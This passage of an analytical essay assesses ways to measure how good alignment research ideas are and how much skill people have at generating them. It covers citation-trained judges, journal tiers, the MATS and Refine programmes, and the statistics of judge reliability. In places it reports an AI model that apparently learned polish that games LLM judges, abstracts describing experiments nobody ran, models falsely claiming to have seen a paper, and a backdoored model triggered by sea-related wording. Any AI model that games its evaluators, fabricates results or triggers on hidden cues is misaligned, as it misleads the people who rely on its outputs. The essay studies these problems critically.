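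To measure improvement, Tong and colleagues asked three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) to choose between the trained model's idea and one from the same model before training, and took the majority vote. No people rated the ideas. The table gives the results for the larger Thinker, and 50% would mean no improvement.

| Judge used in training | Wins, papers from January to July 2025 | Wins, papers from August to December 2025 |
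|---|---|---|
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Same model without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |

The second row shows that most of the improvement did not require citation data. For the earlier papers, training against an ordinary language model produced 23 of the 31.5 points above 50%. That model may already have had some ability to recognize good ideas, or Thinker may have learned to write the kind of abstract that language models rate highly.

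The evaluation cannot separate these explanations, because the three evaluators received the same instructions as the judge used in training, which were to pick which of two "papers" had more citations. Thinker also had to write as if for a typical academic paper, so its abstracts describe experiments that nobody ran. One reports that a new training method recovers correct answers that the original model could not reach. The untrained model made similar claims, so the evaluators were comparing two sets of imaginary results. Gemini explained its choice by calling the trained model's proposal "better-branded". GLM-5 preferred it because researchers could adopt it more easily, which is a better reason to expect citations.

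Tong and colleagues defend the three evaluators by noting that their majority vote was correct on 84.4% of pairs of real papers. That is good evidence of their accuracy on real papers, but Thinker's abstracts came from a model trained to win such comparisons. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an idea's quality and its polish, the two are unrelated, and the standard deviation of polish across drafts is three times that of quality. Choosing the drafts with the highest scores will, on average, add nine points of polish for every point of quality. Other evaluators that reward polish will also report a large improvement.

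Some of the evidence does favour Thinker. The evaluators came from different companies than the judge, so Thinker had not just exploited one model's quirks, and its advantage held for papers published after its training period. It also won 54.2% of comparisons with ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, although those three models were also the evaluators. The results show that Thinker learned to write abstracts that several language models rate as likely to attract citations, but not that its ideas were better.

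Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the ideas by experiment. In the study by Si and his colleagues, model-written ideas lost their early lead at that step. An easier first check would be to have someone restate both ideas in plain words, without invented names or results, and repeat the comparison with human judges. If Thinker's advantage disappeared, most of it probably came from the presentation.

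### Which journal published the work

Citations take years to accumulate, and they depend partly on where a paper appears. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used journals' publication decisions instead. They sorted journals in eight fields into four tiers of prestige, reduced recent articles to their research question and theory, and trained models to predict each article's tier from that summary.

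In management research, 48 journal editors and editorial board members, 174 junior researchers and 11 general AI models received the same task. The test had 120 pitches, 30 from each tier.

| Who predicted | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| General AI models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
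| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The majority votes exclude pitches with tied votes. The editors' agreement on the exact tier was close to chance (0.047 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but their agreement on the rough order was higher, at 0.307. They seem to have shared some sense of which ideas were better but drawn the boundaries between tiers in different places. The trained models' confidence predicted their accuracy, while the editors' confidence did not. The models' most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6% of the time, averaged across all eight fields.

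The comparison is less favourable to the model than it looks. The editors rated how good the ideas were, and Gong and colleagues marked them wrong if their ratings didn't match the journal's tier. The model was trained on 4,479 pitches labelled with that tier. The management pitches came from only 19 journals, so it could have learned which topics each journal tends to publish. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models performed near chance even though they had probably already been exposed to information about journal rankings. But that information doesn't show which topics a journal has recently published.

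The results also depended on how the pitches were written. When the team cut them down to short statements of the idea, one trained model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. A larger one fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so some of what it had learned still worked on the shorter pitches. Gong and colleagues warn that models trained this way may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought. The pitches also came only from published articles, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can recognise a good idea that every journal rejected.

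### Whether later papers pursued the same idea

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score proposals by how closely they resemble later papers. A model receives a research question and up to five earlier papers and writes a proposal. A search then finds the ten most similar machine-learning papers from the following year, another model rates how closely each one matches the proposal, and the highest rating becomes the proposal's score.

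Training on examples built from 2024 papers raised the best model's average score for 2025 from 63.0 to 69.7 out of 100. But each research question the model was given came from one of the later papers, extracted by a language model. Before training, the model scored 62.6 when given only the question and 51.3 when given only the earlier papers. Much of its apparent foresight therefore came from being told what somebody would soon investigate. The test doesn't measure the ability to choose a question, which is a large part of having a new idea.

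Graduate students also compared the trained model's proposals with ones derived from published papers. The model won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10. All three students gave the same verdict on only 5% to 12% of pairs, depending on the quality they were rating. Three people choosing at random among win, tie and loss would all agree 11% of the time, so the even score is very weak evidence that the proposals were equally good. The students agreed more often when they compared the trained model with the untrained one, and they preferred the trained one.

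Wang and colleagues admit that their score favours mainstream and incremental directions, and that a strong idea nobody pursues can score badly. If no one publishes on delayed grading next year, the sealed-answers proposal will score poorly, while a proposal for another variant of a popular oversight method will closely match a new paper. The score also doesn't penalise resemblance to earlier papers, so an old idea can score well if researchers keep returning to it.

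Scoring proposals one at a time also hides repetition, because a hundred versions of the same popular idea could each receive a high score. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that ideas from language models cluster around a few patterns, while those in human papers are more varied.

### Completing safety papers with some findings hidden

A test posted on LessWrong in August 2026 came closer to alignment research. A researcher took four recent AI safety papers and used Claude Opus 4.8 to divide each into its main finding, supporting findings and more exploratory ones. The researcher gave models only the main finding and had them propose up to 64 follow-up experiments. Opus then checked whether any proposal matched a hidden experiment. A match had to make the same change to the same factor, whether or not the model had predicted the right result.

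The number of hidden findings recovered varied more between papers than between models. Across all their attempts, the models together recovered all eight hidden findings of one paper, 11 of 12 for another and seven of nine for the third, but only two of seven for the fourth. That paper showed that a model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes could look safe in ordinary tests and misbehave when a question mentioned the sea. Five of its hidden findings concerned inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly request bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. No model connected the paper to inoculation prompting. Even after the researcher revealed one of the five, no model found the two deepest in 35 further attempts.

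The models' other proposals for that paper were often reasonable. One was to test whether the bad behaviour faded as the wording moved further from fish and the sea. Another was to ask a tester who had not seen the training data to find the trigger. These two earned no credit because the original researchers had not done them. Models also lost no credit for bad proposals, so a model could include six good experiments among 64 without being able to pick them out. With only four proposals, no model averaged more than 2.2 of the eight findings in the most predictable paper.

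The post first reported that two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had memorised one of the papers. A reader pointed out that this was almost impossible, because the paper appeared in December 2025, two months after Haiku's release and seven months after Sonnet's training data ended. The researcher had asked the models whether they recognised the paper, and they had apparently said yes without having seen it.

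The researcher then asked the models to name each paper's authors. None could name any for the disputed paper. Some named four of the five authors of the fish-recipe paper, but those four had also written a well-known earlier paper on the same subject. The reader suggested giving models the title and authors, asking for details of the findings, and comparing the answers with guesses from a model too old to have seen the paper. Both agreed that memorisation probably did not explain the results. The reader was more worried about the small number of papers and whether the instructions had led the models to do their best work.

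A model that recovers a finding it has never seen has produced something new to itself, which is evidence of generative skill. But the test starts from a finding that somebody else chose and showed to be true. An idea nobody has had cannot match a hidden answer, so the test would give a brilliant new proposal the same score as a useless one.

### LessWrong's vote after a year

The alignment community makes its own delayed judgement through an annual review on LessWrong, the forum where much conceptual alignment work appears. Users review and vote on posts that are at least a year old. Pace reported in *2018 Review* that 59 of 430 eligible voters took part in the first review and evaluated 75 posts. *Voting results for the 2022 review* describes a system in which a vote can mark a post as good (+1), important (+4) or extremely important (+9). This is closer to rating a post's promise than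 to deciding whether it is correct.

Karma, the score that readers' votes give a post, records their first reactions. *2019 review voting results* reports little correlation between karma and review votes in either of the first two years, and treats this as a sign that the review was worth the effort. A reader calculated a correlation of 0.355 for the first review, or 0.425 without one post that voters had apparently marked down because of its author. Karma therefore accounted for 13% to 18% of the variation in review votes. A similar comparison for the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a related community, found a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings, but that figure depends on an arbitrary rank given to posts missing from one list.

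A low correlation could mean that voters learned something during the year, or that the second vote was noisy, which is quite possible with 59 people voting on 75 posts. The organisers could check by splitting the voters into two random halves. If the halves agreed closely with each other but not with karma, the low correlation would reflect a real change of opinion. The vote also covers all the forum's subjects, so these correlations may not hold for alignment proposals.

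### When the evaluators share an error

Bowkis and colleagues explain why approval from several evaluators can be misleading. When developers train an AI research agent to produce work that human reviewers approve, the reviewers penalise the mistakes they notice, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly those they miss. Agents may also make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers don't know to look for. Agents with the same weights or training data are likely to make the same errors.

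Adding evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. If three evaluators are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 20% if they always make the same mistakes. The three models that judged Thinker's ideas came from different companies, but they were probably trained on much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

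Combining several kinds of evidence can also mislead an evaluator if they share a source of error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten fail. Similarly, the same researchers cite papers, referee them and write the later ones, so a proposal they all overrate can gather many citations, appear in a leading journal and closely match later papers. Tong and colleagues found that a judge trained on citations could also predict conference reviewers' scores and attention on social media and in the news. They see this as a sign of general scientific judgement, but the judge could get the same result by learning what is fashionable.

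Waiting can correct a shared error if new evidence arrives in the meantime. A physicist who favoured research on the luminiferous aether in 1880 would have looked wise judging by papers from 1885, but mistaken judging by those from 1910, because of new experiments and a new theory. Citations to a new training method provide some evidence of this kind, because other teams have had a chance to try it. A journal's decision provides less, because it comes before most follow-up work. For a conceptual proposal, there may be no new evidence until somebody builds the system it concerns. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overly optimistic safety assessment could then lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

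Anthropic used agreement with experts as the answer key in TASTE because the task had no better one. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing models on research finished after the models' training data ends, where the answer is already known. The hidden-findings test did this, but it ignored the results that models predicted, which were the part with a definite answer. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using tasks that an expert can judge reliably and a non-expert cannot, so that the expert supplies the answer key.

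For conceptual proposals, an organiser could combine these suggestions by testing judges on flaws that critics found later and the proposers accepted. New judges would read the original proposals without the criticism, and the organiser would count how many of the flaws they found. The set would also need some sound proposals, to catch judges who object to everything. The test would measure only skill at finding errors that somebody has already recognised, because the answer key would omit any flaw that the whole field still misses.

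## How mentors and training programmes rate idea generation

Mentors often watch an idea take shape, so their ratings could be better evidence of generative skill than citation counts, which may reflect what became of an idea but not how it arose or who helped. Most of the published ratings come from MATS, the training programme that supplied some of the judges for the TASTE study. It pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones for about three months. The main results in *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* are that 446 fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers and that about 80% of former fellows work in AI safety or security. These figures don't show who had the ideas. Most MATS projects are also empirical, so the programme's ratings are only indirect evidence about conceptual proposals.

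### How MATS chooses its fellows

Mentors in the winter 2023–24 MATS programme chose fellows using their own questions. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that 429 people applied and 15% got in. One mentor asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Another described a trained model that applicants could query without limit but not look inside, and asked what they could find out about what it had learned. Answering that question well requires ideas, but the retrospective doesn't report scores for the answers.

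By summer 2026, about 2,200 people were competing for roughly 120 places at MATS. A language model screened and scored the applications, and mentors then ranked the remaining applicants (MATS, 2026). Many mentors of empirical projects also asked for a test of research taste, in which applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction.

MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 people who took the test. A randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor had ranked would have a higher taste score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor had ranked about 63% of the time. The application score did about as well (62%), although the two scores were almost unrelated. Mentors seem to have seen the taste scores, so some of the link may come from mentors using them.

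The test measures how well applicants judge somebody else's idea, not whether they can produce one. It may also fail to measure the applicant's own judgement. The 24 people MATS flagged for misusing AI tools averaged 64.2 points, compared with 64.4 for applicants in the top grade and 53.2 for those in the next grade.

### What mentors rate

MATS selects and trains people for depth, breadth and taste. It defines taste as good judgement about research direction, including which questions to investigate, which hypotheses to consider and when to abandon a line of work. At the start and end of the winter 2023–24 programme, fellows rated themselves out of 10 on these three qualities and on their theory of change (their account of how their research would reduce the risks from AI). Mentors rated them on the same four dimensions halfway through.

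| Dimension | What the question asked about | Average change in fellows' own ratings | Mentors' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Technical skills for the chosen research | +1.53 | 7.4 |
| Breadth | Understanding of major organisations' research agendas | +1.93 | 6.9 |
| Research taste | Ability to develop and change a research direction independently | +1.35 | 7.2 |
| Theory of change | Understanding of AI risks and ability to plan useful work | +1.25 | 7.0 |

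On the taste scale, a 5 meant that a fellow could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction. An 8 meant that they could usually identify and pursue fruitful directions alone, and a 10 meant that they could lead a research team. The scale comes close to measuring skill at generating ideas, but it doesn't separate having ideas from improving or abandoning them, so a fellow could get a high score by skilfully developing a mentor's idea.

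Mentors gave only one rating, so their scores can't show whether anyone improved. The fellows' own ratings rose, but there was no comparison group, and people who have just spent ten weeks on a course may expect to have improved. Self-ratings may also understate improvement. Rocket and colleagues suggest that some ratings fell because fellows realised they had understood less at the start than they thought.

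For later groups, MATS reports mentors' ratings of domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission, but no longer a separate score for taste. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single factor, overall quality, explains 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow gives high marks for everything. Some of the correlation may be real, since a capable researcher could be good at all four. But if mentors also scored a fellow's ideas, the halo effect would probably influence that score too.

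In MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the average of the four scores ranged only from 7.16 to 7.52 across four cohorts of fellows, which MATS takes as a sign that quality was stable. But if mentors compare each fellow with what they have come to expect from MATS fellows, the average would stay above 7 even if fellows were getting much better or worse.

### Whether anyone else scores the work

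Halfway through the winter programme, each fellow wrote a research plan, and ten former fellows graded the plans out of 100. They gave up to 20 points for the risk that motivated the research, 40 for the theory of change, and 40 for the planned activities and outputs, with no separate score for novelty. The median grade was 76.

The grades also depended on how much the plan mattered to the fellow. In the previous programme, one staff member and seven former fellows graded the plans, and the average was 74. Rocket, Gil and colleagues note in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that some fellows neglected the plan because they did not need it for funding or a place in the next phase. Some mentors told their fellows to concentrate on research instead.

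Many fellows in the winter programme reused parts of their plans to apply for grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work. The fund's decisions, which approved 30 of 42 applications, provided another outside opinion. But the mentors had rated fellows rather than plans, and the retrospective does not compare how different judges rated the same idea.

MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares reviewers' scores for research plans with mentors' ratings of the fellows who wrote them, and with whether those fellows later published anything. The table gives rank correlations.

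| Group | Plan score and mentor's rating | Plan score and later publication |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Eighth | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Ninth | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The publication figures for the ninth group mean little because its fellows had only about six months to publish. The correlations with mentors' ratings average about 0.13. If both scores measured the same quality and each had a reliability of 0.3, similar to one grant reviewer's score, they would still correlate at about 0.3. So noise probably explains part of the weak relationship, but plan reviewers and mentors may also value different things. MATS concludes that mentors' ratings are the cleaner measure of how well a fellow did, but a low correlation can't show which score is the worse measure.

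MATS may already have the data for a better check. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, some fellows received more than one evaluation, which MATS averaged. If the evaluations came from different mentors, MATS could calculate how closely those mentors agreed, but the report doesn't include that figure.

### Refine and productive mistakes

Refine was a three-month programme that the London AI company Conjecture ran in 2022 to produce new conceptual approaches to alignment. Its director, Adam Shimi, would not have bet on any existing alignment proposal, but he thought that flawed proposals could still lead to progress. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (Shimi, 2022) borrowed this idea from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired a colleague for making many mistakes, mostly in the right direction. One of Shimi's examples is Copernicus's model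 of the planets, which at first fitted observations less well than the model it replaced.

This resembles the distinction between an idea's promise and its chance of being correct. It is also hard to use for rating new ideas, because a mistake usually proves productive only after somebody has built on it.

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argued against specialist mentors because newcomers absorb an established researcher's way of seeing the problem and then find it hard to explore a very different approach. He acted as a generalist mentor instead. He looked first for resourceful people, then for unusual ideas and ways of thinking, and only then for an understanding of alignment.

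The five participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how researchers can learn about alignment. For the next ten weeks, they proposed ideas and discussed each one's assumptions, useful parts and failings with Shimi. Participants continued with an idea if it seemed worth extending. Otherwise, they wrote it up and started on another.

The participants published about 25 posts, including one on tying an AI model's internal representations to human ones, which is listed on the Alignment Forum's *Refine* page. Shimi found some of the posts exciting, and all five participants said they would highly recommend the programme. But he had wanted to produce researchers with their own agendas, radically different from established approaches, and in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) he counted none among the five. Two participants were pursuing their own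 ideas, but these were not different enough. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

Shimi gave three main reasons. He had advertised mostly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were too alike. Each participant still needed to improve in at least one important respect, such as generating ideas or coping with independent research. The programme had also spent most of its time on his own concepts and on feedback. Participants first needed more structured exercises, a survey of existing work and early practice at finding holes in their own views. He also came to doubt the programme's aim, because training new researchers leaves them to work out what would solve alignment. Conjecture did not plan to run a second group.

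Shimi had an incentive to call his own programme a success, so his unfavourable verdict is more credible than a favourable one would have been. It is still weak evidence about the method, because the group was small and he reached his verdict only weeks after the programme ended. If each participant normally had a one-in-five chance of developing a radically different agenda, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time.

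Five established alignment researchers had agreed to look at some of the participants' output and say whether it excited them. Shimi reports that several researchers thought the participants understood the alignment problem deeply, but he does not say what they thought of the ideas.

Later programmes have had related aims. The Alignment Mapping Program was meant to produce independent thinkers in AI safety, though independent thinking does not guarantee ideas that are new to the literature. LessWrong's *Research Taste* page lists a 2025 retrospective on the programme's pilot by Alvin Ånestrand, Jonas Hallgren and a co-author. *AFFINE* describes a retreat where participants tutored each other and looked for new ways to frame the alignment problem.

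### Why mentors' ratings are hard to interpret

A mentor may be rating an idea that was partly the mentor's own. In the summer of 2023, about a quarter of MATS fellows had complete control over their research direction, another quarter chose from a list or were assigned a project, and the rest fell in between. The arrangement still varies. *Applying to MATS* says fellows typically define their project with their mentor, while MATS's *Megan Kinniment* page describes a mentor who supplies a list of projects but also accepts suggestions. A reader of the summer 2023 retrospective pointed out that a fellow could produce excellent work on projects supplied by a mentor without learning to come up with new ideas.

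Mentors also compare ideas with their own research agendas. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* warns that mentors' judgements are inconsistent with each other because mentors have different standards and priorities. A fellow who argues that the mentor's whole approach is mistaken may therefore get a lower score than one who suggests a small improvement to it. Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020) mentions a similar worry that mentors in general favour some protégés and push them towards careers like their own.

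How much this affects MATS is unclear. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares the application score with the rankings that 25 mentors or teams gave their applicants. The correlations range from −0.60 to 0.88, and MATS concludes that mentors differ substantially in how closely they follow the score. But only four of the 25 ranked more than ten applicants. In samples as small as the rest, chance would produce about as much spread even if every mentor's rankings had the same weak correlation with the score.

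Mentors also have a stake in their fellows' success. MATS uses their endorsements to help decide who can continue, and a mentor whose fellow continues may gain more help with research. In both 2023 programmes, mentors rated their enthusiasm for further work at an average of 8.1 out of 10. After the summer programme, a reader suggested that people often treat 7 or 8 as neutral. One mentor replied that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving 9s or 10s unless these were obviously justified. An 8 could therefore mean mild approval from one mentor and excitement from another.

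Organisers can normally correct for strict and lenient judges by comparing each score with that judge's average, but this doesn't work when a mentor rates only one fellow. MATS expected 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its *Summer 2026* programme, so many mentors may have only one. Suppose a strict mentor gives their only fellow a 6 and a lenient mentor gives theirs an 8. Each score equals the mentor's average, so the correction removes the whole two-point gap, including any part that reflects a real difference between the fellows.

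### What mentors can see

Mentors have much more evidence than prize judges. In the winter programme, the median fellow communicated with their mentor for two hours a week, or about 20 hours over ten weeks. The judges in *TASTE* had about six minutes to score each proposal. A mentor can ask what a vague sentence means, watch the fellow respond to an objection and see what happens when the fellow tries to carry out the idea. In the study by Si and colleagues, carrying out the ideas exposed problems that reviewers of the written versions had missed.

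Mentors also see the ideas that a fellow abandons. A fellow who proposes ten schemes, finds the flaws in nine and submits the tenth has shown more skill than one who submits a similar scheme that a friend suggested, but a prize judge would see two similar essays. *Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers* draws on interviews with seven current or former MATS mentors, who had noticed that many fellows became discouraged when they could not quickly find a promising direction. This reaction is useful evidence about someone's ability to keep generating ideas, and it would not appear in a finished proposal.

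This advantage depends on fellows being open with their mentors. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that fellows may hide problems from mentors who will help decide whether they can continue. MATS's research managers meet fellows separately and help uncover such problems. One mentor said that without a research manager, they would probably have missed some problems or noticed them much later. At Refine, Shimi tried to avoid this difficulty by evaluating people only when he selected them and after the programme ended.

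Mentors are a good source of evidence about how a fellow works and where an idea came from, but their judgment alone is a poor measure of how good the idea is. Mentors could record each idea when it first comes up, along with any hints they gave, and leave the scoring to people who don't know the fellow.

### Proposals from before and after training

Neither MATS nor Refine has published a blind comparison of proposals written before and after training. No other alignment programme appears to have done so, although researchers have run controlled trials of creativity training in other fields. Former fellows' own accounts don't provide this evidence either. In a survey of 123 of them, summarised in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, they said the programme had helped their careers more through connections and a stronger résumé than by directly improving their skills.

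MATS's research plans would not work as the later proposals in a before-and-after comparison, because fellows write them with a mentor's help and have no matching plan from before the programme. The application question about a model that applicants can query but not look inside would be a better starting point. Applicants answered it before they had a mentor, and MATS could set a similar question on the last day of the programme.

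## Whether a gain from training could be detected

Suppose a programme set its fellows a problem on the first day and a similar one on the last, and asked strangers to score the answers. An improvement would be detectable only if it were large enough to distinguish from noise in the judging. Psychologists have tried to measure gains in creativity since at least the 1970s, also without ground truth, and their results suggest what to expect.

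### Creativity as whatever experts agree on

The psychologist Teresa Amabile published the best-known method for judging creativity, the consensual assessment technique, in 1982. She argued that people who know a field share a sense of what is creative in it, even if they can't define creativity. She defined a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is.

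*A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) lists Amabile's main rules for judging creativity. Judges should know the field and score alone, with no new training, discussion or specific guidance. Each judge sees the products in a different random order and compares them with each other, not with the best work in the field. When researchers use a new kind of task, the judges also score other qualities, such as technical skill, to check that their creativity scores measure something different. Cooper and her colleagues did almost the opposite with critiques of arguments, giving their raters a detailed rubric and hours of discussion.

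Researchers usually want a reliability of at least 0.70. When Amabile had judges score children's collages, psychologists reached 0.73 and art teachers 0.88. But these figures are the reliability of a panel's average score, typically from five to ten people, and a large panel can look reliable even if its members hardly agree. In a study of about 200 poems, ten poets reached 0.83 and 106 students reached 0.94, but ten students reached only 0.53.

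The reliability of the panels of ten implies a reliability of about 0.33 for one poet's scores and about 0.10 for one student's. Individual poets were about as consistent as grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (0.34), and individual students were about as consistent as the researchers in *TASTE* before discussion (0.09). Filtering made agreement harder in *TASTE*, but the comparison still shows that much of the technique's good reputation comes from averaging judges' scores.

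The technique also doesn't test whether the experts are right, because it defines creativity as whatever they agree is creative. That may be acceptable for a poem, but an alignment proposal can fail even if many experts admire it. Higher scores for trained people would show that their proposals impressed experts more, but not that the proposals deserved more work.

### How large a gain to expect

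Scott, Leritz and Mumford's *The Effectiveness of Creativity Training* (2004) combined the results of 70 studies. Training raised scores by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, enough to lift an average person above about 75% of untrained people. The gain was 0.75 on tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many answers to an open question, such as what an object could be used for. It was 0.35 when people had to make a creative product, which is closer to writing a proposal. The average gain was 1.00 in small studies and 0.35 in large ones.

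That last difference is a warning sign, because journals may publish small studies only when the results are impressive. Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024) examined this in *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, using 169 studies, 48 of them unpublished. All 169 had a control group that did not receive the training.

| Studies | Average gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All 169 | 0.53 |
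| Published | 0.58 |
| Unpublished | 0.38 |
| All 169, corrected for publication bias | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| The 19 best designed | 0.28 |
| The 19 best designed, corrected for publication bias | 0.09 to 0.13 |

A typical result came from 53 people. If half of them receive training, the measured gain must be at least 0.55 to be statistically significant. If the true gain is 0.3, fewer than one such study in five will find a significant gain, and those that do will report at least 0.55, nearly double the true figure. A reader who sees only the significant results will conclude that training works very well.

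The corrections rely on assumptions that nobody can check, and one method gave an estimate of 0.14. Sio and Lortie-Forgues set that estimate aside, partly because the method tends to give low estimates when results vary widely, as they did here. Haase, Hanel and Gronau, in *Creativity Enhancement Methods for Adults*, also found an average gain of 0.53, but they included methods such as meditation and drugs, so the match adds little support for the higher figure. About 0.3 seems a reasonable guess for the true gain, and 0.1 is quite possible.

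Even a real gain on these tests might not mean better research ideas. Two-thirds of the studies used only a test of divergent thinking, and Sio and Lortie-Forgues cite an estimate that scores on such tests correlate at only 0.17 with real-life creative achievement. Only 23 of the 169 studies tested people again later to see whether the gain lasted.

### How many judges a dependable score needs

The next calculations assume that judges' scores follow a bell curve. If two judges' scores have a correlation of *r*, the judges put a random pair of proposals in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. Researchers in *TASTE* agreed 53% of the time before discussion, which implies that *r* is about 0.09.

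If the judges are interchangeable, *r* is also the reliability of one judge's scores. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of an average over *k* judges as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). The table shows how many judges it takes to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common standard for scores that affect individuals.

| Correlation between two judges | Pairwise agreement | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|
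| 0.094 (*TASTE*, before discussion) | 53% | 39 |
| 0.20 | 56% | 16 |
| 0.34 (health grants) | 61% | 8 |

At the six minutes per proposal that Baig and colleagues allowed, 39 judges would spend a total of almost four hours on each one. The figure of 39 is also very uncertain, because even if the few hundred comparisons behind the 53% were independent, the true agreement could be from about 48% to 58%. About 13 judges would be enough if the true agreement were 58%, but no number of judges would be enough if it were 50% or below.

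The formula assumes a random sample of proposals, so it doesn't suit the *TASTE* benchmark, where Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one confident judge had scored at least two points apart. Agreement on those pairs was 77%, which the formula would convert to a correlation of 0.75, suggesting that two judges are enough. Suppose two judges have a correlation of 0.2. They agree on 56% of random pairs, but on about 67% of the pairs that the first judge scores three standard deviations apart. The judges are equally reliable in both cases, so the increase comes from the choice of pairs. A training programme has to score all its students, including those whose proposals are hard to tell apart.

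### Separating the person from the proposal

Even a perfectly reliable score for one proposal says little about its author, who may have had one lucky idea. Suppose that the variation in scores has three sources:

- lasting differences in skill between people (15%)
- differences between proposals by the same person (25%)
- differences between judges reading the same proposal, including random error (60%)

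These shares are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for alignment proposals. They are probably generous, since they imply that one judge's score for a proposal has a reliability of 0.40, which is higher than the reliability of one judge's score for a health grant.

If each person writes one proposal and one judge reads it, the score measures the person's skill with a reliability of 0.15. With three proposals per person and three separate judges for each proposal, the variation between proposals falls to 0.25/3 and the variation between judges to 0.60/9. This raises the reliability to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.083 + 0.067), or 0.50.

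Suppose training raises skill by half a standard deviation of people's true skill. With perfect measurement, a trial needs 64 trained and 64 untrained people to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gain. With noisier scores, each group needs about 64 divided by the scores' reliability.

| What each person provides | Reliability | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect measurement | 1.00 | 64 |
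| One proposal, one judge | 0.15 | 427 |
| One proposal, nine judges | 0.32 | 199 |
| Three proposals, three judges each | 0.50 | 128 |
| Nine proposals, one judge each | 0.61 | 104 |

The last three designs all use nine readings per person, but they work better when those readings are spread over more proposals. Nine judges reading one proposal can establish that it is good, but not that its author could write another good one. But writing nine proposals is a lot of work, and people may write the later ones carelessly.

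The study would need many more people if judges agree as little as they did in *TASTE*. If one judge's score has a reliability of 0.094, and skill makes up the same proportion of the real differences as before, three proposals with three judges each would require about 282 people per group. One proposal with one judge would require about 1,800.

### Comparing these numbers with real programmes

In summer 2026, MATS had roughly 120 places, and about 600 empirical applicants reached the last stage of selection. If MATS chose 240 suitable people and drew lots for the places, it would have 120 in each group, just short of the 128 per group needed with three proposals and three judges each. With one proposal and one judge, it would have to combine four cohorts.

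A half-standard-deviation gain may be too optimistic, though. The corrected gain of about 0.3 from creativity training already reflects the noise in the tests, and a trial needs about 175 people per group to detect a gain of that size in test scores. For a gain of 0.1, it needs about 1,570 per group, or 13 cohorts. Refine had only five participants. Even with five controls and perfect measurement, it could have reliably detected only a gain of about two standard deviations, enough to move an average participant into the top 3%.

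Creativity researchers have mostly run trials that were too small. Only 5% to 7% of the studies that Sio and Lortie-Forgues collected had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.3. A small trial of an alignment programme that found no significant gain would therefore be poor evidence that the programme had failed. The tie between human and model proposals in *TASTE* was uninformative for the same reason.

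### Why one student's gain is harder to detect

A programme might also want to know which students improved. Subtracting each student's first score from their last removes much of what the two scores have in common but keeps the noise from both.

Suppose each score has a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.5, and the first and last scores have a correlation of 0.4. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. Noise contributes 0.5 from each score, or 1.0 in total, so only 0.2 reflects real differences in how much students improved. The reliability of the difference is therefore 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. If a student's score rises six points more than average, the best estimate of the student's real gain is one point more than average.

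Falling scores are equally hard to interpret. Even if training raised skill by an average of half a standard deviation, about 37% of students would score lower at the end than at the start. A mentor who looked at those students individually might conclude that the course had harmed them.

Subtracting first scores from last scores is also a poor way to compare groups. In this example, a trial that did this would need 154 people per group, while one that ignored the first scores would need 128. A trial would need about 108 if it used the first scores to predict the last ones and then compared how far each group exceeded its predictions.

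### A workable trial

Existing records can't replace a trial, since MATS's mentors don't score fellows' ideas separately. A programme could run a trial as follows:

1. The organisers publish their analysis plan. They then choose more suitable applicants than they have places for and assign the places at random.
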